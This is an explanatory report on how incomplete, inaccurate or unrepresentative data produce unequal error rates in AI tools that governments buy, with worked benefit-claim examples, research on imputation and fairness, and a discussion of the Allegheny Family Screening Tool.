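# Data quality, representativeness and completeness as sources of bias in AI bought by governments

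## What are data completeness, representativeness and accuracy, and how do governments buy AI?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to match travellers' faces at airports, analyse benefit claims and find the places that most need attention after a disaster. They often buy these systems from companies. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress.

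Many AI systems that governments buy learn patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new people. When the records leave some people out, misdescribe them or come from a different population, the system can make more mistakes about one group than about another. Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outcomes. The properties of data that affect it most directly are completeness, accuracy and representativeness. These can be hard for a buyer to check because the supplier often holds the records the system learned from.

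### Three properties of a dataset

In an invented example, a national benefits agency pays housing support to 100,000 households. Its staff can review only a fraction of the claims each year, so the agency buys a tool that ranks claims by how likely it is to have overpaid them. Staff review the highest-ranked claims first. The supplier trained the tool on 40,000 claims that caseworkers had already reviewed.

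Completeness means that the data includes the people, events and fields the task needs. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), written by the Government Data Quality Hub for UK civil servants, gives the example of a school with 300 pupils that collects 294 emergency phone numbers. The field is 98% complete, though some of the numbers may be wrong. In the housing data, a paper application that nobody typed in is a missing record, and a claim with no entry for hours worked has a missing field. Assessing completeness also requires knowing whose entries are missing and why, because the percentage doesn't show this.

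A recorded value is accurate if it is true of the person or event it describes. Values can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. The UK Government's *Meet the data quality dimensions* points out that a claimant's circumstances change, and with them the housing benefit due. An income figure that was right in January may be wrong by June. Accuracy can also mean how often a model's answers are right. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "statistical accuracy" to distinguish it from the accuracy of data.

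Representativeness is whether the make-up of the data matches the population and setting in which the system will be used. It is the hardest of the three to define. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) found no generally accepted definition of a representative sample, and two of the meanings they collected can conflict. A sample can be a miniature, in which every group has the same share as in the population, or it can provide coverage, which only requires every relevant group to appear. If tenants under 21 head 2% of households, a miniature of 1,000 claims contains 20 from this group. An analyst who needs reliable findings about young tenants might include 200 instead, and the sample would no longer match the national proportions.

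A sample cannot match its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call that ideal impossible, partly because nobody can check every variable. Someone has to choose which variables matter, and if the agency does not, the supplier will already have done so. According to *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, even a perfect sample of one population "says nothing about performance" in another. This is a strong claim, since two populations usually have something in common, but a buyer cannot know how much without testing.

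A dataset can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the 40,000 claims are a full record of reviewed claims in the capital, with no blanks and every value checked against payslips. They are complete and accurate for the capital, but they do not represent a country where many claimants farm or work by the season. A random national sample with no blanks is representative and complete, but it is inaccurate if the incomes are two years old. If the incomes are right but a third of the claims lack an entry for hours worked, the sample is incomplete.

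Official guidance does not always separate completeness, representativeness and accuracy. The Government Data Quality Hub treats unrepresentative data as an accuracy problem, while the Victorian Government's *Data Quality Guideline* (2018), from Australia, lists representativeness separately. Listing it separately is more useful to a buyer because the two problems have different remedies. For example, correcting every entry in the capital's records would not add any farmers to the data.

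How complete, representative or accurate data needs to be depends on its use. The UK Government gives the example of a patient record, where a missing allergy entry is dangerous but a missing email address may not affect care at all. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024) says that data can be fit for purpose without doing equally well on every dimension, and that the same data may matter for one task and not for another. The two-year-old incomes might be good enough for forecasting next year's housing budget, where an analyst can adjust the total for wage growth, but they are a poor basis for choosing which household to investigate.

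The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies the same idea. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, the data behind high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties, must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". Under the Commission's text of *Article 3*, the provider states that purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the firm or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it out under its own name. A supplier that sells a tool for urban rental claims has therefore chosen a standard its data can meet, and an agency that then uses the tool on farm tenancies is going outside the stated purpose.

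### Training data, test data and error rates

A system's developer fits the model to training data and checks it on separate test data before release. Once in use, the system receives live input data, which for the ranking tool are current claims. Wrong incomes in the training data can distort the ranking of many households, while a wrong income in a live claim misplaces only that household. Faults in the test data can hide both problems.

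GAO describes a test set as a subset of the data that is large enough to give statistically relevant results and representative of the whole dataset. Such a test set has the same gaps as the dataset it comes from. If the supplier holds back 8,000 of the capital's 40,000 claims for testing, the tool can score well without ever having processed a seasonal worker's claim.

Each training claim also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here, a caseworker has labelled each claim "overpaid" or "correct". If nobody recorded the outcome that matters, developers may use a proxy label, such as health spending in place of illness.

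The tool can flag a household that the agency paid correctly (a false positive) or fail to flag one that the agency overpaid (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of correctly paid households that the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of overpaid households that it misses. To look for bias, the agency calculates both rates for each group, especially groups defined by a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Suppose the agency tests the tool on 1,200 claims that its staff have reviewed in full.

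| Result of the test | Non-disabled claimants | Disabled claimants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overpaid, flagged | 80 | 12 |
| Overpaid, not flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Correctly paid, flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Correctly paid, not flagged | 810 | 135 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 200 |

The agency paid 900 non-disabled claimants correctly, and the tool flagged 90 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. It flagged 45 of the 180 disabled claimants who were paid correctly, a rate of 25%. The tool missed 20 of the 100 non-disabled claimants who were paid incorrectly, a false negative rate of 20%, and 8 of the 20 such disabled claimants, a rate of 40%. Both error rates are therefore higher for disabled claimants.

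A supplier could describe the same tool as 86% accurate, because it is right about 1,037 of the 1,200 claims. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about 1,080 of them, or 90%. The ICO gives the similar example of a spam filter. If 90% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

Some sources also quote the share of flags that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Of the 57 disabled claimants whom the tool flags, 45 (79%) had done nothing to warrant a flag. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so a buyer needs to know which one a sales document contains.

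The 40% in this example is based on only 20 overpaid claims, so two more misses would raise it to 50% and two fewer would lower it to 30%. A coverage sample helps here because a sample that mirrors the population has too few cases from small groups to measure anything well. The agency also needs to know which claimants are disabled to draw up the table.

A false positive may mean weeks of questions and a delayed payment for a household that needs the money. A false negative lets an overpayment continue, and the household may later have to repay it. The ICO advises organisations to prioritise avoiding the errors with the most severe consequences.

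### Four purchasing arrangements

What an agency has bought determines who can fix a fault in the data. Buying for Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement*, a guide for government buyers in the Australian state, lists ready-made AI, bespoke AI, existing software that gains AI in an update, and services that depend on the supplier's AI. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* distinguishes bespoke systems, off-the-shelf systems and products with AI embedded in them. For questions about data, sorting purchases by whose records shaped the system is more useful.

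When an agency buys a finished product, the supplier has already trained it and the agency provides only live input. The US Department of Homeland Security's fixed-price licence for facial matching software, one of the purchases in GAO's review, appears to be an example. The buyer can test the product and reject it, but cannot change the training data.

A supplier may instead fine-tune a product on the agency's records. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI describes fine-tuning as adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for a specific task, often with a small dataset. The agency can correct the records it supplies, but this does not remove what the model learned earlier from other people's data.

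An agency has the most control when it buys a system built to order, because it can help choose the records and define the labels before training starts. Faults in the data are then likely to be the agency's own. The US Department of Veterans Affairs considered existing offerings, then awarded a single vendor a new contract for a custom AI system that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers.

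The last arrangement is access to a general-purpose language model, which a developer has trained on a very large amount of text for a wide range of tasks. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use. The benefits agency might use such a model to summarise claimants' letters for its reviewers. It can't realistically inspect all the training text and controls only the instructions and documents it enters, so the completeness problem becomes a letter missing from the file. It can still count errors by group, for instance by comparing how often summaries omit a relevant fact from letters in fluent English and in broken English. These counts become outdated as developers update their models.

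Some agencies acquire AI they did not ask for. When the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that was not among the agency's stated requirements.

### From needs statement to renewal

The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) divides a purchase into four stages, from preparation and planning to ongoing management. GAO divides it into the periods before, during and after the contract award, but the steps are much the same. The benefits agency, for example, might want the ranking tool tuned on its own claims.

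Procurement starts with a needs statement that specifies which claims the tool will rank, for whom, and which errors would do the most harm. The agency holds its claim records and can still correct them freely, while each potential supplier holds its own training data. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues rules for US federal agencies, tells them in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) to convene a team from several disciplines at this point. The team also makes an initial judgement about whether the system will be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as access to benefits.

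The next stage is market research, when OMB wants agencies to seek demonstrations, where practicable, in conditions close to real use. A supplier that demonstrates on its own sample data chooses what the agency sees. If the agency wants to see the tool rank the agency's own claims, it has to lend the supplier a sample of them or host the tool on agency machines. Suppliers can still change anything about their products at this stage.

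The agency uses the tender documents to set what bidders must disclose and what the tool must achieve. The agency does not have to share its claims data yet, and bidders do not have to share their training sets, which they can still add to. Buying for Victoria advises buyers to request the technical information they need to judge risk and suitability. This is a good stage to ask where the claims in the training data came from, because bidders are still competing and have a reason to answer.

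During evaluation, the agency can run each bidder's tool on labelled claims that it has kept private and tabulate the errors. Only the agency should control this test set, because a bidder that has seen the claims can train on them and make the score worthless. The ICO tells organisations to examine and test what suppliers say about their products during procurement. But Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* that US procurement rarely took performance and evaluation into account. They interviewed only 11 officials and had funding from Google Cloud. More recently, officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to set good evaluation criteria because they lacked technical expertise.

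The agency's bargaining power falls once it signs the contract. Until then, it can refuse to release its claims data. Afterwards, its rights to see the supplier's data, have errors corrected or carry out a data audit (a documented check of the data and of errors by group) depend largely on the contract's terms. OMB requires terms that permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's consent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did not obtain certain data rights at award, so it could not share the output of a damage-assessment tool with state and federal partners.

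After signing the contract, the agency sends its claims data to the supplier to tune the model, so each holds a copy. When a caseworker corrects a claimant's income, only the agency's copy changes. The supplier's copy keeps the old figure until the agency sends the correction, and the model keeps whatever it learned from that figure until the supplier retrains it. The agency's best chance to insist on corrected data and retraining is the acceptance test, which the tool must pass before the agency accepts and pays for it.

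The agency's staff and claimants constantly change the live data, while the supplier usually controls the model. Populations also shift, so a tool that ranked last year's claims well may do worse on this year's, a problem specialists call drift. The Australian Government's *Statement 17* tells agencies to maintain a live test dataset to check systems in operation, but they may also need the supplier's cooperation. Emergency management officials told GAO that, to meet a deadline, they had used an existing contract to buy AI that would help communities plan for hazards, and that the contract's terms did not let them make the vendor test the system after award. Suppliers may also add AI to a product midway through a contract without the buyer's knowledge, and Buying for Victoria suggests terms that require the buyer's approval first.

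An agency can reopen a contract's terms at renewal. OMB's 2025 rules also apply to older contracts if an agency exercises an option to extend them after the end of September 2025. By renewal, the agency has newly reviewed claims and can decide whether the supplier may retrain the tool on them. Those claims need close checking first, because staff will have reviewed mainly the households that the tool ranked highly, and the new labels will describe few others.

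## How do missing records and blank fields produce unequal errors?

An agency's data can leave out a person entirely, such as a tenant who never applied for housing support because the form came only in English. It can also leave out an event, such as a job loss that a claimant told nobody about. Blank fields are the only gaps that someone can find by looking through the data.

Even the largest clinical datasets cover only a small fraction of the population, and they represent the communities with the best access to care, according to *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI*. These records alone cannot show how a model would treat the people left out of them. An agency has to compare its records with an outside source, such as a census, to find out who is missing.

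Unrecorded events are easy to overlook because the record seems complete. Databases can also disguise blank fields. If a system stores a blank as zero, a question that nobody asked appears to have been answered "no". In *Still More Shades of Null* (2025), Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues mention a job application that selects "AL" by default, so applicants who skip the question appear to have answered it. Some blanks are correct, however, such as a partner's income for someone who lives alone.

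### How uneven recording becomes uneven error

Suppose an agency uses rent arrears to find tenants who need help to avoid eviction. Groups A and B each have 1,000 tenants, 200 of whom need help. Caseworkers have recorded arrears for all 200 in group A but for only 100 of the 200 in group B, perhaps because many of B's landlords don't report them. The database stores the blanks as zero.

The agency buys a model that finds 80% of the tenants in need whose arrears are on record and none of those whose arrears are not. It finds 160 of the 200 tenants in need in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B, so it misses 20% of those in A and 60% of those in B.

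The model applies the same rule to everyone, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from what caseworkers wrote down. A supplier could truthfully report that the model finds 80% of recorded cases in each group. A test set taken from the same records would not reveal the difference, because it has the same gaps.

There is some evidence of this effect in a model that prioritises emergency patients. In an experiment cited in *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a 2026 review, racial differences in the completeness of health records made the model's predictions measurably worse for the affected groups.

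### Why the values are missing

Whether an agency can repair a gap in its data depends on what caused the gap. Statisticians sort the causes into three categories, which date to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. The names are confusing, since "missing at random" does not mean the blanks are purely random.

| Category | What the chance of a blank depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the person | A scanner skips every fiftieth form |
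| Missing at random | Only values that are on record | Young claimants skip the question about hours more often, and everyone's age is on file |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or something else that is off the record | Claimants with irregular cash work skip the question because of that work |

Let R indicate whether a value is missing and X stand for all the values, recorded or not. Values are missing completely at random if P(R | X) = P(R), and missing at random if P(R | X) = P(R | recorded part of X). If neither holds, they are missing not at random.

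When values are missing completely at random, an agency can drop the incomplete rows and lose only precision. When they are missing at random, it can estimate them from people with the same recorded characteristics, such as claimants of the same age. When they are missing not at random, the dataset doesn't contain enough information to correct for them, so the agency must get outside information, such as payroll data on a sample of people who skipped the question, or rely on an assumption.

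The data usually can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values. Caseworkers may know, so they are worth asking. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, write that most missing values in real-world data are missing not at random, although theoretical work often assumes the easier categories. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concludes that developers need to model the cause of the gaps to train a fair model accurately.

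If 10% of incomes are missing in group A and 40% in group B, and chance alone determines which ones within each group, the values are missing completely at random within each group but not in the two groups combined. Correcting for the missing values then requires knowing each person's group, and agencies often lack that information.

### What happens when a developer deletes or fills in the blanks

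Most models cannot process a blank, so someone has to deal with it beforehand. The usual treatments shift errors, as the tenant example shows. Suppose the database keeps blanks as blanks, and another 100 tenants in group B, who need no help, also have a blank for arrears. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model never wrongly flags anyone whose record is complete.

| Treatment of blanks | People missed in A | People missed in B | People wrongly flagged in B |
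|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Store as zero | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 of 800 |
| Delete the rows, then test | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 of 700 |
| Fill in the average | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 of 800 |
| Add a "missing" indicator and flag all blanks | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

Deleting incomplete records makes the groups look equal by removing the people whom the model would fail. It also changes what the model learns, because only 100 of group B's remaining 800 tenants are in need, so the group's rate of need appears to be 12.5% when it is really 20%. An agency cannot delete a new applicant, so it still has to decide how to handle any blank fields in their application.

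Deletion is nevertheless the default in most statistical software, according to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, a 2026 paper. The paper explains that deletion leaves estimates unbiased if the chance of a blank does not depend on the outcome and the model has the right form. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* adds that logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, can still work when blanks depend on the outcome alone. Its estimates are generally biased when blanks depend on both the outcome and the factor under study, as in the tenant example, where they depend on need and group.

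Filling in a blank field with a value is called imputation. If a recorded sign of arrears counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average is 300 out of 1,800, or 0.17. Blanks filled with this average are much closer to "no arrears" than to "arrears", so the model still misses the 100 people in need whose sign is blank.

Filling blanks in a field such as income with the average can produce errors in different directions for different groups. Suppose monthly incomes average $3,000 in group A and $2,000 in group B, and the agency has incomes for 900 people in A and 600 in B, with 400 people in B left blank. The average of the recorded incomes is $2,600, which is $400 too low for A on average and $600 too high for B. If the agency fills the blanks with this figure, those 400 people will look richer than they are on average, and a tool that ranks households by need will pass over some of them.

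Jeong and colleagues calculated the gap between two groups' errors when a developer fills every blank with the best single value, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error across all the blanks. If the blanks are random within each group, the gap between the groups' squared errors is the absolute value of (pB − pA)(mB − mA)² + (VA − VB), where p is a group's share of the blanks, m is its average and V is its variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. In the income example, group B has 80% of the blanks, so the best single value is $2,200, which is off by $200 on average for B and $800 for A. The best single value leans towards the group with more blanks, whereas the ordinary average leans towards the group with fuller records.

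To address this, Jeong and colleagues suggest filling blanks with a separate average for each group where that is legal and ethical. But *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) proves that filling in by group can make the data worse for the marginalised group. This could happen if, for example, doctors test only the sickest patients in that group. The group's recorded average would then describe only those patients, and using it to fill the blanks would make everyone else in the group look ill.

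A "missing" indicator is an extra column that marks whether a field was blank. In a simple scoring model, it lets the developer add or subtract a fixed number of points for a blank. In the tenant example, half of the people with blanks are in need, so the model might learn to flag everyone with a blank. In group B, it would then miss only 10% of those in need but wrongly flag 100 people. That may be acceptable if flagged people are offered help, but much less so if they are investigated for fraud.

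Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, proved that filling in blanks (imputation) can discard information that no later step recovers. For any loss of accuracy below one-third, there is some dataset on which the best fair model trained on filled-in data is at least that much less accurate than the best one trained with the blanks left in. This holds for every imputation method and any amount of training data. It is a worst-case result, so a buyer can't use it to estimate the loss on an ordinary dataset. Feng and colleagues also warn that adding indicators to mark missing values gives people a reason to hide information if a blank would count less against them than the truth.

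A buyer can introduce a new error if it fills in blanks differently from the supplier. Jeong and colleagues show that if the two methods differ, even a model with no gap between groups in training can develop a gap in use. How much the gap can grow depends on how common blanks are in each group and how far the filled-in data differ. They note that people who release a model may not say how they handled blanks, sometimes for privacy reasons. An agency that buys a finished product should therefore ask for the method before it sends in live data.

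### What experiments have found

Caton, Malisetty and Haas, in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that the standard datasets in fairness research don't reflect the missing values found in real applications. Researchers usually start with complete data, remove some of the values and compare ways of handling the gaps.

Feng and colleagues report that in a US survey of more than 23,000 high school students, 35.5% of White and Asian students gave no education level for a second caregiver, compared with 51.0% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger share of single-parent families in the second group. Many of these blanks are therefore correct, and filling them with an average education level would record a second caregiver who does not exist.

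Jeong and colleagues used this survey along with data on US criminal defendants and on adults' incomes. They erased values from the defendant and income data at different rates for each group. They filled the blanks with either averages or values from similar people, then applied several methods for making models fairer. Neither way of filling the blanks was always best. On the income data, one fairness method did clearly better with averages and another did slightly better with values from similar people. Their own method, which builds decision trees that handle blanks directly, was more accurate than its rivals on the defendant data for the same gap in false negative rates. On the school survey, a rival had the smallest gap, about one percentage point. Jeong and colleagues chose erasure rates that made the uncorrected models clearly unequal, so the experiment can't show how often blanks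 cause gaps of that size.

Feng and colleagues made three versions of the defendant and income datasets, one for each category of missing data. Indicators performed about as well as imputation when values were missing completely at random or at random, and much better, especially on accuracy, when values were missing not at random. This fits the theory, because in the last case a blank carries information about the missing value.

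Researchers disagree about how deleting incomplete rows affects fairness. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019, expanded in 2021) found that rows with blanks seemed fairer than complete ones. Arif Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of rows in a table. They read the result as evidence that deleting incomplete rows can make a model less fair. Their reading is more useful to a buyer, but in their own experiments on a bank marketing dataset, deletion sometimes reduced the gap between groups. They had set up the missing data so that disadvantaged people withheld information that might hurt their chances, and deletion removed those rows.

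Their study is the largest of these experiments, covering 15 ways of handling blanks, seven datasets and 29,736 runs. In the main tests, they introduced blanks at a rate of 30% and measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate (100% minus the false negative rate). With most imputation methods, this gap stayed close to that of a model trained on complete data, at about 1 percentage point on a heart disease dataset, 10 on an income dataset and 20 on the bank dataset. One method that cleans the data and trains the model together cut the gap on the bank data to about 10 points, but slightly widened it on two other datasets.

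Filling in missing values accurately does not guarantee equal decisions. Zhang and Long found in 2021 that the accuracy of imputation, as this filling in is called, differed more between groups as blanks became more common and less evenly spread between them. Arif Khan and colleagues tested whether such differences carried through to the model. On a diabetes dataset, four methods filled in values almost equally well for both groups, but the resulting models still had gaps of 4 to 12 percentage points.

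These results are consistent with the tenant example. The blanks were less uneven in the diabetes data, where some questions lacked answers from 20% of women and 10% of men. The diabetes models could also use other fields, while the tenant model had only one sign. A buyer has more reason to worry when the score depends mainly on a single, unevenly recorded field.

More recent studies also find no imputation method that is a safe default. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Missing Data Imputation*, a 2026 summary of several studies, Mangussi, Abreu and Lorena erased between 5% and 60% of values from public datasets. The imputation method, the share of blanks, their cause and the type of model all affected fairness, and gains in fairness often reduced accuracy. One neural-network method achieved nearly perfect fairness scores but classified people poorly. A tool that flags nobody also has identical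 error rates in every group, so a supplier should report each group's error rates, not just the difference between them. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, which used hospital records, found no method that was consistently better for marginalised groups.

### When fuller records make people look riskier

Uneven recording can also harm the people an agency has the most data on. Suppose 1,000 parents use public clinics and 1,000 use private ones. In each group, 100 parents have been treated for a drug problem. Ten of those 100 now endanger a child, and no other parents do. Only the public clinics share their records with the county. A tool that flags every parent with a treatment record wrongly flags 90 of the 990 safe parents who use public clinics (9%) and none of those who use private clinics. It also misses all 10 dangerous parents in the private group.

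Critics have raised this problem with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home to Pittsburgh, introduced in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect to the county's hotline, the tool produces a score from 1 to 20. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that it used more than 100 variables, including earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. By the time the county adopted a second version in December 2018, the tool used hundreds of data elements, according to Allegheny County (2019).

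The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Staff then decide whether to investigate reports over which they have discretion, such as those of neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The law requires an investigation of every report of alleged physical or sexual abuse, so the tool does not affect those.

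Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool relies on records of poor families' use of public services. Richer families pay for private therapists, drug treatment and childcare, which do not appear in the county's data. The same behaviour can therefore raise a poor family's score but not a richer family's.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of screening decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the share of children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Workers' overrides reduced that gap to 9 points. A gap in investigations does not necessarily mean a gap in errors, since the two groups might differ in need.

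The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group have also criticised the tool. Their articles are listed on *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects coverage of the county's services, along with Associated Press reports on Justice Department scrutiny and on how the tool may flag parents with disabilities. According to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, families cannot easily challenge a misleading record because neither they nor their lawyers may know the score.

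The county, which developed the tool with the researcher Rhema Vaithianathan, replies that the score only supplements staff's judgement. Allegheny County (2024) also argues that the alternatives are worse, because checklists that workers fill in by hand have to be short, often include subjective items and are prone to mistakes. Before 2016, the county had no assessment tool, but its screeners could already look at families' historical information. This is a fair point, because the uneven records existed before the tool did, but the tool turns them into a score for every eligible call.

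Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool did not increase the share of referred children whom the county investigated. The evaluators had no randomised trial, mainly because the county had decided against one for practical reasons. Their finding doesn't answer Eubanks's criticism, because the tool could change which families are investigated without changing how many. The summary also reports that the tool appears to have changed the pool of children investigated.

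The county was still defending the tool in May 2024, and its website has an undated page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, about the tool's development and evaluations. Neither shows whether hotline staff still use it in late 2026.

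## What happens when the training data do not match the population served?

The housing agency's ranking tool could fail seasonal farm workers for several reasons. The supplier's 40,000 training claims may include too few farm workers for the tool to learn what their claims look like. The data may include enough of them, but the same facts may predict different outcomes for farm workers than for office workers. Or the tool may have learned from another region or an earlier year, when the people or the rules were different. A buyer needs to know which problem it has, because collecting more data solves only some of them.

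### Too few examples of a group

What a model can learn about a group depends more on the number of its members in the training data than on their share. In the housing example, tenants under 21 head 2% of households, so a training set of 40,000 claims that mirrors the population contains 800 of theirs. If the agency overpaid 10% of claims in every age group, the tool has only 80 overpayments among young tenants to learn from, compared with 3,920 among everyone else. Another sample of 80 could have produced a noticeably different rule.

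Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grow. For any one group:

error ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here m is the number of training cases from the group, n is the total number of training cases, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Adding cases from any group shrinks the second term, but only cases from the group in question shrink the first. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

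If p is one-half, m^p is the square root of m, so quadrupling the number of cases from the group halves the first term. The table uses invented constants for young tenants, with σ² equal to 2 and the other two terms adding up to 8 percentage points. The training set stays at 40,000 claims, so each added claim from a young tenant replaces someone else's.

| Young tenants' claims in the training data | First term | Total error |
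|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 10 points | 18% |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 13% |
| 6,400 | 2.5 points | 10.5% |

The first halving takes another 1,200 claims and the second takes another 4,800, for half the benefit.

An exponent of one-half may be optimistic for government records. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found exponents near one-half in only one, a set of animal and vehicle pictures (0.47 and 0.54). For photographs of skin lesions, the exponent was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 for younger patients. At 0.20, quadrupling the data cuts the first term by only 24%, and halving that term takes 32 times the data.

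These estimates are also unstable. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading them as exact. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) fitted the same formula to new experiments and found that small changes in the method or the data points changed the estimates a lot. In those experiments, the effect of a group's share of the data on its results was closely related to how clearly the model's internal representation separated the groups. A buyer can expect diminishing returns, but should be sceptical of a supplier's exact figure for how many cases are enough.

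A proportional sample may not minimise errors across the whole population. Rolf and colleagues proved that if their formula holds with the same σ and p for every group, the best mix gives groups of below-average size at least their share of the population, and usually more. If p is one-half, the best training set for the housing tool would contain about 2,800 young tenants' claims (7%) instead of 800. This would cut the formula's first term by almost half for young tenants and raise it by less than 3% for everyone else.

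Rolf and colleagues also trained models on different mixes while keeping the total number of cases fixed. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the pictures, or when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin photographs. Between the extremes, overall error barely changed, although the error for each group could change considerably. A supplier could therefore improve the mix with little loss of overall accuracy. Giving extra weight to a small group's cases during training helped less than including more of them.

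Choosing the best mix of training data in advance is harder. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to estimate the best mix for a new training set of 40,000 reviews. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### When more data does not help

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that comes from which cases happened to be in the training set. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that remains however many samples the developer draws, because the model cannot represent the group's pattern. "Misfit" is a clearer name for it, since "bias" can also mean a difference between groups. Noise is the error that comes from what the recorded fields leave out.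 If two claims look identical on file and the agency overpaid only one of them, no model can classify both correctly.

A group's error is then noise + misfit + variance. For yes-or-no decisions, the exact formula also adjusts the noise and variance for cases where the typical prediction is not the best one. The gap between groups A and B is:

|(noise A − noise B) + (misfit A − misfit B) + (variance A − variance B)|

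Adding more cases mainly reduces variance, while a more flexible model can reduce misfit and recording more facts about each person can reduce noise. Differences between groups in variance, misfit and noise can cancel out, so equal error rates don't prove that the data serve both groups equally well. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a developer can close the gap in error rates only by obtaining more information or making worse predictions than the data allow.

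More training data can reduce bias without eliminating it. Researchers trained a model to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. But they estimated that even unlimited data from the same population would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

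Part of the remaining gap seemed to come from missing detail in the data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded data may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in which case dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

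A small group does not always have a higher error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates but similar death rates, so death rates don't explain the gap either.

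More data can even move errors from one group to another if the same fact means different things for different groups. Suppose the housing tool flags a type of claim when the agency overpaid more than half of the claims of that type in the training data. The data include 900 city claimants whose incomes change from month to month, and the agency overpaid 540 of them. The data also include 100 farm workers with changing incomes, but the agency overpaid only 5 of them because their pay follows the harvest.

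The data have no column for occupation, so the model treats these as 1,000 claims of one type. Since 545 are overpaid, it flags all 1,000, including those of 95 farm workers whom the agency paid correctly. If the supplier adds 300 more farm workers with the same rate of overpayment as the first group, 560 of the 1,300 claims are overpaid, or 43%. The model then flags no claims and misses all 540 overpaid city claimants. An occupation column would let it treat the two groups differently, even with the original 1,000 claims.

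### Moving a system to another place or time

When an agency moves a tool to a new region, the mix of people may change even if each group's claims follow the same pattern. Suppose the tool is wrong about 5% of salaried claimants and 20% of seasonal workers. In a city where 5% of claimants are seasonal workers, its overall error rate is 5.75%. In a farming region where half are seasonal workers, it is 12.5%. The tool is no worse for either group, but the agency now makes more than twice as many mistakes per claim.

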